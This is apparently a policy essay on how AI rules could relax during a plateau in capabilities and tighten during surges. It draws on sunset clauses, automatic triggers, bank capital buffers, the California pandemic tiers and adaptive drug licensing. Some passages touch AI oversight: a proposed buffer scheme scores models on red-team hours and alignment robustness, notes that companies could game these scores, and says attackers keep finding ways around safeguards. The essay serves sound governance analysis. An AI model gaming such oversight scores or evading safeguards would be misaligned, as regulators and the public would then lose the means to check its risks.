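Kevin Frazier, who also co-wrote the proposal to delay AI rules until compliance is cheap, wants legislators to use sunset clauses in AI laws. He worries that rules outlive the technology they were written for. US truck drivers, for example, must put warning triangles on the road near a stopped truck, which makes little sense for a truck without a driver. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier would keep plain sunsets mainly for emergencies. For other laws, he suggests an evaluation period, after which legislators vote on whether to continue. They would decide in advance how long the period lasts, what criteria to use, how large a majority renewal needs and whether a renewed law faces another review.

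Frazier admits that sunsets have often disappointed. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, then make the law permanent after a poor review. Vague clauses also leave companies unsure whether to invest in compliance. He proposes that AI researchers help write objective criteria and that independent experts, such as university law centres, publish assessments before legislators vote on renewal.

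This would be better than a bare date, and clear criteria would help with Kysar's complaint about planning. It does less about her complaint that legislators ignore what they learn. The states already have professional reviewers, and the fight over Section 702 continued even though the FBI's searches for Americans' data had fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Both sides knew the number had dropped, but they disagreed about whether the remaining searches should need a warrant, which no evaluation could settle.

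If a legislature won't accept a sunset, Frazier would settle for regular reviews. He cites a study of hundreds of reviews by 22 federal agencies, in which the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90% of the time, and infers that legislators probably make many mistakes too. The 90% includes small clarifications as well as outright repeals, so it is weak evidence that most rules are wrong. It does suggest that officials will fix a rule when they can change part of it instead of having to keep or repeal the whole thing.

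He also proposes sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the regulator shows it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for instance, fell behind its deadlines for writing rules. A law with both clauses would need its evaluation period to start when enforcement does. Otherwise a slow start could use up most of the period, and legislators would be judging a law that had barely operated.

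### When the date falls in a surge

A more basic problem with using sunset clauses to respond to a stall is that they expire on a fixed date, whether or not capability growth has slowed. Suppose Congress had passed a frontier AI law in April 2024 with a two-year sunset. It would have come up for renewal in April 2026, the month when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. That same month, Congress could extend Section 702 only through two short extensions, even though the intelligence agencies wanted it renewed. An AI law with less powerful supporters could easily have lapsed while capabilities were surging.

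A sunset clause can also keep a rule in force too long. If capability growth stalls just after a five-year renewal, companies might carry an unnecessary duty for almost five years, or two and a half on average if stalls are equally likely to begin at any time. A shorter term reduces the wait but creates more chances for the law to lapse while capabilities are still growing. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, a law with a five-year term has an 81% chance of surviving its two renewals in a decade, while a law with a one-year term has about a 35% chance of surviving its ten.

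A grace period like the one in Section 702 would give legislators time to repair an accidental lapse, but it wouldn't help them find out whether capability growth had stalled. They could find out with a conditional sunset, under which the law would end only after an evaluator had found a plateau. The date would then mainly set when the evaluator checks. Lawmakers could instead require continuous checks and have the rule change automatically with the results, an approach Kysar discussed in a later article, *Dynamic Legislation*.

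## Automatic triggers that relax a rule when a measurement changes

A law can change without a new vote if its text ties it to a measurement. In 1981, for example, Congress voted to link US income tax brackets to inflation. Without that link, rising prices had pushed people into higher brackets even when their pay bought no more, which raised their taxes without a vote.

Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, sorts the ways around gridlock in Congress into three classes:

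- "Veto bridges" are procedures that make a bill easier to pass, such as the budget rules that protect some tax bills from being blocked by a minority in the Senate.
- "Prompting legislation" threatens Congress with a bad outcome unless it acts. Sunset clauses belong here.
- "Dynamic legislation" updates itself according to criteria that Congress chose in advance.

A trigger that relaxes a rule is dynamic legislation if a published number sets it off, but not if an official has to apply a general standard, such as whether a drug has an accepted medical use.

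Kysar prefers dynamic legislation mainly because Congress has to act only once, so legislators can't demand something from lobbyists at every renewal. She also argues that interest groups fight less over a future adjustment when they don't know whom it will help. This second advantage would mostly disappear for AI, since it's clear which companies would gain from lighter testing rules.

Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, distinguishes two kinds of automatic adjustment. Indexing moves a rule in small steps, as with tax brackets. A trigger makes a larger change once a measurement crosses a threshold. For instance, a US programme dating from 1970 extends unemployment benefits in states where the unemployment rate passes a set level.

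Kamin contrasts both with an alarm bell, which only alerts Congress. A 2003 law requires a warning when general tax revenue is projected to cover 45% or more of the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The warning went out every year from 2007 to 2013, and Congress passed nothing in response. If an AI law only required a report on slowing progress, lawmakers could easily fail to act on that too.

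### Choosing the number

Kysar and Kamin agree that automatic adjustment works best when lawmakers can measure the change and know in advance how the rule should respond. Kysar adds that a single index is better than a list of circumstances, because the law is easier to draft and legislators worry less about its consequences. But legislators still have to agree on the index. Economists have argued for decades about how to measure inflation, and in 2017 Congress switched the tax code to a different measure.

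The unemployment rate is a good indicator for detecting recessions. Kamin calculates that it rose by at least half a percentage point in six months during all eleven US recessions between the Second World War and 2017. On average, the rise reached that size three and a half months after the recession began. Excluding the months just after a recession, this threshold gave only two false alarms.

State tax laws show what can go wrong. Some states have passed tax cuts that take effect only when revenue reaches a target. These closely resemble a downward trigger, since both ease a burden when a measurement reaches a set level. In 2014, Oklahoma tied its cuts to estimated revenue. The estimates triggered a cut while the state's deficit was growing rapidly, and legislators had to repeal the trigger to prevent another. The District of Columbia tied its cuts to revenue it had already collected, which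 grew, and the cuts took effect in 2018. Kysar concludes that triggers should use several years of data and ignore temporary rebounds. For AI, that would mean relying on the measured performance of existing models over several years and giving no weight to forecasts that progress is about to slow.

Whether a trigger fires also depends on the people who produce the measurement. Canada's pension law raises contributions and freezes inflation adjustments to benefits if the system's actuary finds that the system can't fund itself over 75 years and politicians don't agree on a remedy. Kamin reports that this has never happened, but that political pressure on the actuary may have prevented it once.

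A formula also can't adjust to information that isn't among its inputs. Kamin's example is a carbon tax, which could adjust automatically to emissions but not to new research on how strongly carbon warms the planet. Similarly, a trigger tied to a capability index wouldn't respond if researchers discovered that an old model could help someone build a weapon, so an official would need the power to step in.

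### Bank capital that rises and falls

Bank regulators have tried to combine a formula with that kind of power. A bank's capital is its funding from shareholders, which can absorb losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, created a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that national authorities can require when lending grows too fast and stop requiring later. The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

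The formula starts from the credit-to-GDP gap. Credit here means all lending to households and businesses, and the gap is the difference between its ratio to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. If the gap is g percentage points, the suggested buffer is

- 0 if g is 2 or less
- 2.5% × (g − 2) / 8 if g is between 2 and 10
- 2.5% if g is 10 or more

If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the suggested buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £100 billion of these assets would need £1.25 billion of extra capital.

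Authorities don't have to follow the formula. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells them to calculate and publish the result, consider other evidence, and explain their decision. According to ESRB (2014), a recommendation by the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's version follows "guided discretion", which combines a rule with the authority's own judgement.

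The formula needs this flexibility because the gap can widen when GDP falls. Suppose credit is 150% of GDP, on trend, and the economy then shrinks by 10% while credit stays the same. The ratio rises to about 167%, and the formula gives the maximum buffer during a slump. The Basel Committee warns authorities against following the formula in this case. Even so, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article defending the measure, concludes that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

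The pandemic was the buffer's first big test. On March 11, 2020, the Bank of England cut the UK's buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. It said this could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and Hong Kong from 2% to 1%.

Discretion had helped Britain beforehand. British credit was well below its trend, so the formula suggested no buffer, and the Bank of England had something to release only because it had set a higher figure. But discretion also allowed American regulators never to raise their buffer above zero, so they had nothing to cut. Gould and Van Loo (2025), in *Legislating for the Future*, blame the wording of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis, which says only that regulators "shall seek to make" capital requirements countercyclical. They would have preferred a fixed mathematical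 link to economic indicators.

It is less clear that banks used the capital they had gained. Large banks in Britain and the euro area ended 2020 with higher capital ratios than they started with. Economists at the European Central Bank found that banks with little capital to spare lent less to companies than banks with more, which suggests they were reluctant to run down what they had. Governments were also guaranteeing many loans at the time, which makes it hard to tell how much the lower buffers added to lending.

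Banks also had reason to expect the requirement to return. The Basel Committee recommends that authorities say how long a release should last, and the Bank of England promised at least a year. The UK buffer didn't return to 1% until December 2022. An AI developer might likewise keep its full testing programme after a rule eased, out of caution or because it expected the rule to come back. The easing would then save it little, but it would be ready if capabilities surged.

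The evidence from 2020 is also a limited guide to AI because regulators released the buffer when a crisis had arrived and banks needed the capital. A plateau in AI capabilities would be more like a lending boom that fades without a crash. The Basel Committee says authorities can release the buffer gradually in that situation.

### Thresholds that arrived early

Two central banks found that a measurement can reach its threshold before the condition it stands for has been met. In December 2012, with US unemployment at 7.7%, the Federal Reserve said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that expected inflation remained under control. It expected unemployment to reach that threshold around mid-2015. In August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%, the Bank of England made a similar promise with a threshold of 7%, which it expected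 to take about three years to reach.

Unemployment fell much faster. The British rate was below 7% in data published the following April, eight months after the promise. The US rate dropped from 6.7% to 6.3% in April 2014 alone.

The US unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. Suppose 92 people have jobs and 8 are looking, so the rate is 8%. If two of the 8 stop looking, the rate falls to 6 out of 98, or 6.1%. It is now below a threshold of 6.5%, even though nobody has found a job. Something like this happened in April 2014, when the US labour force shrank by about 806,000 people in a month.

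In Britain, employment was growing, but output per worker was stagnant and wages were weak. The Bank of England still saw spare capacity in the economy, though it had expected much of it to be gone by the time unemployment fell to 7%.

Neither the Fed nor the Bank of England raised rates when its threshold was crossed. Both had said that crossing the threshold would only lead them to reconsider rates, and both replaced the threshold with a broader assessment in early 2014. The Fed raised rates in December 2015, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. With an automatic trigger, American borrowers would have faced higher rates about 20 months earlier.

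The statistic that Kamin found so good at detecting the start of a recession was therefore a poor guide to the end of one. Lawmakers would need to test an AI index for the specific purpose they choose. An index that reliably detects a surge might be bad at confirming a stall. For instance, once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer show improvement.

### California's coloured tiers

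During the pandemic, California ran a system in which restrictions eased and returned with published numbers. From August 31, 2020, the state placed each of its 58 counties in one of four tiers:

| Tier | New daily cases per 100,000 people | Positive tests | Indoor dining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | More than 7 | More than 8% | Closed |
| Red | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8% | 25% of capacity |
| Orange | 1 to 3.9 | 2 to 4.9% | 50% of capacity |
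| Yellow | Less than 1 | Less than 2% | 50% of capacity |

If the two measures pointed to different tiers, the stricter one applied. A county had to stay in a tier for at least three weeks and meet the next tier's targets for two weeks in a row before it could move down. It could move down only one tier at a time. If its numbers got worse for two weeks in a row, the state moved it back up.

Waiting for two weeks of bad data proved too slow, as daily cases had doubled in about ten days by mid-November. On November 16, the governor announced that the state would act on a single week of bad data and could move a county up several tiers at once. The state kept the longer waits for easing restrictions. That day's changes left 41 counties, with about 94% of the population, in the purple tier.

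In December the state added stay-at-home orders for any region where less than 15% of intensive-care capacity was free. It lifted them in January using four-week forecasts, but at first it didn't publish the data behind those forecasts. Residents and businesses who had been able to follow the tier numbers each week couldn't check this decision.

California also changed the thresholds. In March 2021, after health workers had given two million vaccine doses in the hardest-hit areas, it let counties leave the purple tier with up to 10 daily cases per 100,000 residents instead of 7. Vaccination had made a given number of cases less dangerous. An AI rule could likewise ease as defences against misuse improved. The state ended the tier system on June 15, 2021.

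### Easing slowly, tightening quickly

California's final arrangement is a reasonable model for AI because it eased in partial steps after a long wait and tightened after a short one. Banking rules have the opposite timing: authorities announce increases in the buffer up to 12 months ahead so that banks can raise the money, but cuts take effect at once because a delay could restrict lending in a crisis. With AI, the dangerous delay would be in tightening the rules once capabilities started to grow again.

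A trigger can also use different thresholds for easing and tightening. Kamin describes a 2011 proposal by the Obama administration that would have cut spending and raised taxes automatically if the national debt didn't fall as a share of the economy. The measures would have switched off if unemployment rose by half a percentage point in six months. Under a re-tightening clause, they would have switched back on only once unemployment was below 8.5% and had been falling for six months.

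For example, suppose a law requires outside testing of every frontier AI model before release and tracks progress with Anterola and colleagues' capability index, which has risen by about 16.4 points a year. If the index gains less than 2 points a year for two years, testers check only a sample of releases. If it then gains 4 points within six months, full testing returns immediately. A 16-point jump like that of Mythos would restore full testing on the day the model was scored.

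Growth between the two thresholds leaves the testing requirement as it is. If the law used 2 points a year for both, full testing would stop after the index gained 1.9 points one year and resume after it gained 2.1 the next, even though growth had barely changed.

Reducing testing to sampling, rather than ending it, matters as much as the thresholds. If the law dropped testing altogether, the testers would find other jobs, and tightening the rule again couldn't bring them back in a day. Sampling would keep a smaller team working and practiced.

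Lawmakers should also decide what happens if nobody publishes the index. Gould and Van Loo describe how companies used lawsuits to slow down the Environmental Protection Agency, which missed its deadlines. Congress responded by writing strict default rules that would apply if the agency failed to produce its own. Delay now hurt the companies, so they sued less often, and the agency met its deadlines. Likewise, if full testing stayed in place until an evaluator found a stall, AI developers would have a reason to cooperate with the measurement.

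### A capital buffer for AI

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the bank buffer to AI systems that companies use internally, for research or for testing and producing other software. The proposal begins as a voluntary pilot. Companies, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans. Each company would also have to meet safety requirements that depend on how risky its systems are, and Mehta calls these requirements buffers.

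The main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, an estimate of how much damage a model could do across the industry if it pursued harmful goals:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and other software it could affect, with 1 for the most widely used model. A capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum R for powerful models and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

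In Mehta's example, a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a research agent. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, so

ECAR = 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

That is below an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the model's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these higher values, which give about 6.4 × 10^25, so the company's incomplete disclosure puts the model in the strictest tier.

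Two other scores can add to the requirements. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with less weight for testers who work for the company or have limited access. The model in the example has 1,680 hours of testing, but only 588 count toward the required 1,000. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop adding users and tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. It would also have to stop the model from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit.

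These requirements depend on how risky a system is now. Mehta also ties them to how quickly the industry is changing, using a Capability Surge Index. The index is the recent rate of change in total ECAR across the most important AI companies, supplemented by benchmark trends and news that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Requirements tighten during surges and relax in calmer periods. Mehta argues that rules that ease during plateaus are more likely to survive changes of government.

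The index works by guided discretion, like the credit-to-GDP gap. The coordinator must respond to it publicly but makes the final decision. The index covers a period of weeks to a few quarters, because AI changes faster than the credit cycle. If a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, controls can tighten at once, without waiting for the index to change.

On the most sensible reading of this design, only the part tied to growth would relax in a stall. A company whose model had a high ECAR would still need strong controls after years without progress. However, Mehta doesn't specify how low the index must fall, for how long, or how far the requirements would then ease.

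The index might also show a surge during a stall, because total ECAR would keep rising if companies kept using several times more compute each year without gaining capability. The opposite error is more dangerous. R compares each model with the most widely used one, so it wouldn't change if every model's users tripled. If compute and autonomy held steady, the index would show no surge even as many more people and systems came to depend on AI. The benchmark trends would help with the first error but not the second, so the coordinator would need a separate measure of total use.

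Mehta concedes that the banking analogy has several limits:

- Nobody can audit an AI model's capability as they can a bank's balance sheet.
- No market constantly updates a price for the risk that an AI company poses.
- AI can change within weeks, which leaves officials little time to think.
- A central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a harmful AI system has spread.

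Regulators needed decades of bank reporting before they could measure how one bank's failure might spread to others. Mehta accepts that the AI scores are estimates built on other estimates and might give false reassurance, and proposes testing them in exercises first. Banks have gamed their own risk models, and AI companies could do the same with these scores.

The strongest reason to be careful about easing AI rules is that a regulator who relaxes them too early may have no way to undo the damage. A bank regulator who releases a buffer too early can still count on the central bank for help. An early version of Mehta's system should therefore probably tighten rules automatically but require an official to decide publicly before easing them.

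### Scales that only tighten

Other proposals for self-adjusting AI laws pay less attention to easing. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany wants legislators to pass rules now that take effect as AI develops, so that legislators don't have to predict how far it will advance. The proposed laws could respond to either harms or benefits to society. For example, unemployment benefits might increase if AI destroyed jobs, while job growth could bring better sick leave and lower corporate subsidies. The law would also restrict children's access to AI if it harmed their education, or give schools more money for AI if it helped.

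Skladany's rules for the models themselves mostly get stricter as models become more capable. Developers would have to remove more material about human psychological weaknesses from their training data, for instance, and fewer people would be allowed to use specialised medical research models. These scales only tighten because Skladany presumes that AI will keep getting more powerful.

A scale like this would stop tightening if capabilities plateaued, but it wouldn't loosen, because it depends on the level of capability. That suits rules about what models can already do. For a rule about rapid change to loosen during a plateau, legislators would have to tie it to the rate of growth.

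Gould and Van Loo would probably worry less about this omission. They argue that Congress finds it easier to weaken financial rules than to strengthen them, because industry lobbies hard and the public loses interest after a crisis. If an automatic rule turns out too strict, a later Congress can relax it. On that view, triggers are most useful for tightening rules. But their evidence comes mainly from banking, and a later Congress might relax an AI rule for reasons unrelated to whether capabilities have stalled. A trigger for relaxing the rule would at least set out in advance what evidence should justify doing so.

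## Adaptive licensing, where permission widens as evidence accumulates

Adaptive licensing means giving a narrow permission first, then widening or withdrawing it as evidence comes in. An automatic trigger needs a published number that tracks the danger. Medicines regulators rarely have one, so some of them loosen restrictions on a drug in steps as they learn how it affects the people who take it.

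Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues set out the idea in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). Under traditional licensing, a drug's official status changes overnight from experimental to safe and effective, although the evidence is the same as the day before. Adaptive licensing replaces that single approval decision with several smaller ones.

### From a small group to a larger one

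Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. The company, the regulators and the organisations that pay for drugs agree on what evidence the company will collect, and by when.
2. The company tests the drug in a small group, usually patients without a good treatment, and regulators approve it for that group only.
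3. The company runs more trials and gathers data from ordinary medical care.
4. At several points, regulators review the results and widen the approval, narrow it or withdraw it.

At every stage, a drug's expected benefits must outweigh its expected risks for the patients concerned. Regulators can be less sure of this at first. They would normally want clear and convincing evidence, but could grant an early licence on the balance of probabilities if they kept monitoring the drug. Eichler and colleagues stress that this extra uncertainty "can only be temporary", and that regulators need the power and the political will to withdraw a drug that performs worse than expected.

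European regulators had already widened some approvals in this way. In 2015 they extended the use of Soliris, a drug for a rare blood disease, from patients who had needed transfusions to patients who hadn't. According to EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop*, they relied on a patient registry because a trial that left some patients untreated wasn't appropriate.

### Europe's pilot

The EMA tried the approach from 2014 to 2016 under the name "adaptive pathways". Companies submitted 62 applications, the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings, and seven went on to formal advice, according to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*. The agency judged most of the proposals unsuitable and advised those companies to take the traditional route.

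The pilot ended before regulators had approved any of the drugs, so it tested whether people could agree on a plan, but not whether regulators would withdraw a drug if the plan went badly.

Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016) criticise adaptive licensing in *“Adaptive pathways” to drug authorisation*. They point out that nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the larger trials that follow, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work. Follow-up studies of drugs with conditional approval in the EU took a median of four years, and half finished after substantial delays. Doctors can also be slow to give up a treatment after evidence turns against it.

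Davis and colleagues also distrust data from ordinary care. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart attacks, but randomised trials overturned the finding. An AI regulator would face a similar problem. A model's first customers may be more careful than later ones, so a clean record among them could be misleading.

Prescrire's *EMA's report on adaptive pathways* (2016), a joint statement by three groups of critics, called the pilot a failure. It quoted the EMA's own report, which found that most companies' plans for using data from ordinary care were vague. The EMA was more positive, because the pilot had brought together regulators, patients and the bodies that assess drugs' value to plan in advance. But after a workshop in December 2016, it decided to build on the pilot within its existing advice service. Workshop participants broadly agreed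 that the approach should focus on serious unmet needs where randomised trials aren't possible. Eichler told them that regulators also needed an exit strategy for drugs that turn out worse than expected.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much longer experience with a similar scheme. Since 1992 it has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

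*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

However, companies often delivered the promised evidence late. The health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original deadline, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Public insurers spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with overdue trials, according to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. In an extreme case that BioWorld reported, the final results for the lymphoma drug Folotyn were due in 2030, more than two decades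 after its approval.

For cancer drugs, it matters a great deal whether the company has already started the trial when the FDA grants approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, measured the time to full approval, and Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, measured the time to withdrawal:

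| Median time after accelerated approval | Trial already under way | Trial not yet under way |
|---|---|---|
| To full approval (102 approvals) | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| To withdrawal (31 approvals) | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

Drugs that lengthened patients' lives took a median of 2.15 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A long delay is therefore a warning sign, and an AI regulator could reasonably treat missing test results as bad news.

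Congress reformed accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report progress every six months instead of every year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. Only one of 11 novel drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had no confirmatory study under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*.

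Companies have contested only three withdrawals. The two before the reform took 11 months for the cancer drug Avastin and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The one after the reform, for the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months, which is encouraging but is only a single case. The FDA had also begun withdrawing more cancer approvals before Congress acted, so the recent increase isn't entirely due to the law.

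Better procedures also don't guarantee that officials will act on bad results. In 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children. In the confirmatory trial, treated patients improved by 0.65 points more than patients on placebo on a 34-point scale, a difference that could easily have been chance. The FDA still gave the therapy full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the therapy. Families protested, and the FDA let patients who could walk have it again. A regulator who tried to restrict a popular AI model would probably face similar protests from the businesses that used it.

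### Moving a medical device to a lighter class

The FDA can also loosen the rules for a whole type of product. It sorts medical devices into three classes. In class III, the strictest, makers generally need FDA approval before selling a device. In class II, they usually only have to notify the FDA in advance and meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of device. A device belongs in class II if the basic rules for all devices aren't enough to make it safe and effective, but the FDA has enough information to write special controls (FDA, 2026).

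The FDA can move a device to another class by more than one legal route. On one route, it must publish a proposed order with a summary of the scientific evidence, hold a meeting of an expert panel and consider public comments. It can use the same route to move a device from class II up to class III if the evidence shows that the existing controls aren't enough.

On August 17, 2026, the FDA moved a group of genetic tests that doctors use with particular cancer drugs from class III to class II (PolicyRisk, *Cancer Tests Downgraded to Class II*, 2026). It had done the same in May for devices that stimulate bone growth from outside the body. Makers of the bone devices must still provide images showing that bones have fused, and test for overheating and reliability (PolicyRisk, *FDA Downgrades Bone Stimulators to Easier Approval Class*).

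AI regulators could replace an open-ended review with a fixed list of tests once they understand how a type of model goes wrong. A new company would then benefit from what regulators had learned about its competitors' models. But the list would be reliable only as long as new models resembled the old ones.

### Evidence about a product and evidence about a field

An adaptive licence loosens because people have learned more about one fixed product, while a plateau trigger would loosen because a whole field had stopped changing, and either can happen without the other.

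Suppose businesses have used one model for two years without a serious incident, while rival companies' models have improved rapidly. Regulators could ease that model's licence, but a plateau trigger wouldn't fire. Now suppose the frontier has been flat for two years and a company finishes a new model at the same level. A plateau trigger could reduce the testing required for this model on its first day, before anyone has used it. That would rely on the new model being much like existing ones, but its safeguards might be worse.

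Product evidence also takes time to collect. Cancer drugs typically took about three years to move from accelerated to full approval, whereas AI developers often replace a frontier model within months. During rapid growth, many models would be obsolete before their licences had loosened much. In a plateau, companies would have less reason to replace a model, so evidence about it could build up. Adaptive licences would therefore be most useful in the conditions that set off a plateau trigger.

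Evidence about an AI model also goes out of date faster than evidence about a drug. Last year's drug trial results remain useful because the drug's chemistry and the human body stay much the same. Even when a model's weights don't change, attackers keep inventing and sharing ways around its safeguards, so testing should never stop completely.

### A licence for one model

Consider a hypothetical licence for a frontier model that runs on its developer's own servers. The licence covers one version of the model, which can search the web but can't run code, and allows access only for businesses that the developer has vetted. Testing becomes less frequent as the developer builds up a record:

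| Period | Outside tests for dangerous abilities | Routine reports to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | Every month | Every week |
| Months 7 to 18 | Every three months | Every month |
| From month 19 | Every year | Every three months |

To reach the next period, the developer must complete every test, report on time, fix any serious problem and show that its monitoring would detect misuse. Over three years it would go through 11 rounds of outside testing instead of 36. It would still have to report serious incidents immediately, and its safeguards and security would stay as strict as on the first day.

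A simple calculation shows why the safeguards should stay. Suppose customers use the model in n sessions, serious misuse occurs in a share p of them, and monitoring catches a share q of that misuse. If sessions are independent, the chance that the developer detects nothing is

(1 − pq)^n

If a fraction p of sessions involve serious misuse and monitoring catches a fraction q of those, the chance of detecting none in n sessions falls to 5% when p is about 3/(qn). Suppose monitoring finds no serious misuse in the first six months, over 30 million sessions, and catches half of the misuse that testers secretly stage. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 5 million, but at that rate there could still have been six serious cases. That might be tolerable for fraud, but not for attempts to build a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that sessions are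 independent, which real ones aren't, since an attacker who finds a working method can use it repeatedly. A good record is a reason to test less often, but it can't show that the safeguards are unnecessary.

Several events would void the lighter duties and bring back monthly testing:

- **Further training.** This can change both a model's abilities and its safeguards. The licence should let developers make urgent safety fixes first and test them afterwards, or they might put off fixing problems.
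- **New tools.** If the developer let the model run code, for example, the earlier record would say little about what it could now do.
- **Wider access.** Good behaviour by vetted businesses is weak evidence about the general public. Publishing the weights, which is irreversible, would need a separate decision.
- **New information.** Researchers might discover a way around the safeguards, or find that earlier tests had understated the model's abilities.

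If the developer added training, tools or users, the changed version would start again at month 1. The developer could keep offering the old version to its original customers on the lighter terms.

Lawmakers could combine this licence with a plateau trigger. During a confirmed plateau, a new model similar to one with a good record might start at month 7 instead of month 1. If growth resumed, later models would start at month 1 again, but businesses could keep using the models they already used. Tightening the rules would probably be easier politically than it was with Elevidys, because the regulator wouldn't have to take anything away from existing users.

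### Who has to prove what

Under the model licence, the developer bears the burden of proof. Full testing continues until the developer shows that lighter testing is justified, much as a company that contests its model's classification under the EU AI Act has to justify the challenge. The developer has most of the relevant data, and the default of full testing gives it a reason to produce that data. The public can therefore be more confident that duties won't loosen just because a regulator is short of staff or afraid of a lawsuit. The regulator should still choose the outside testers, since a developer might pick lenient ones.

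Once a drug is on sale under accelerated approval, the company can keep selling it while its trial runs late, and in practice the burden shifts to the FDA to make the case for withdrawal. Prescrire (2015) published a similar objection to adaptive pathways, that they would postpone even more of the burden of evidence until after a drug goes on sale. A licence for an AI model could avoid this by making each period of lighter testing expire unless the developer renews it with new evidence. If the yearly test results didn't arrive, monthly testing would return without a hearing.

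Adaptive licensing also gives companies a more believable promise of lighter rules than a plateau trigger does, because each company knows what evidence it needs and can produce that evidence itself. Under a plateau trigger, a developer can't prove that the whole field has stalled, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. And since every developer would benefit from lighter rules, each might leave the others to supply the evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by easing the rules only for developers that let evaluators examine their unreleased models.

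## Regulatory ratchets and the cases where rules did loosen

Adaptive licences are designed to loosen, but many people expect ordinary rules only to get stricter. A regulatory ratchet is a tendency or legal bar that lets rules move in only one direction, usually towards strictness. It can come from political habit, a law that forbids weakening the rules, or a standard that tightens automatically as technology improves. If ratchets are strong, lawmakers have more need for a trigger that loosens rules, but also more reason to doubt that it would work.

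### Powers that outlast a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs described the political ratchet in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In a war or a depression, the public wants quick action and officials take on new powers. They give up some of these powers afterwards, but government stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. For example, suppose government spending starts at 100 and would normally grow by 2% a year, reaching about 108 after four years. A crisis pushes it up to 150, and by the end of the fourth year it has fallen only to 120. If 2% growth then resumes, spending stays about 11% above its old path.

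Higgs thought that crises leave behind agencies and legal precedents and, more importantly, change people's beliefs about what government can and should do. For instance, in 1943 Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for World War II, and employers still do. The Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's book, says the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures.

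The statistical evidence for ratchets in government spending is mixed. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, spending as a share of GDP rose in recessions and fell only part of the way back in expansions. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, found apparent ratchets in US data since 1800 at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. Once he allowed for war-related spending and for the way one year's spending resembles the last, only the First World War and Depression ratchets were still clear. Both coincided with a change in the underlying growth of spending, so they may not be ratchets.

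Econlib's *Government Spending* adds that a ratchet can't explain why US spending was stable for so long before 1929, or why it grew steadily after 1953. In a debate on Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which developed a big government even though it stayed out of both world wars. This objection is weaker, because Higgs never claimed that crises cause all growth in government.

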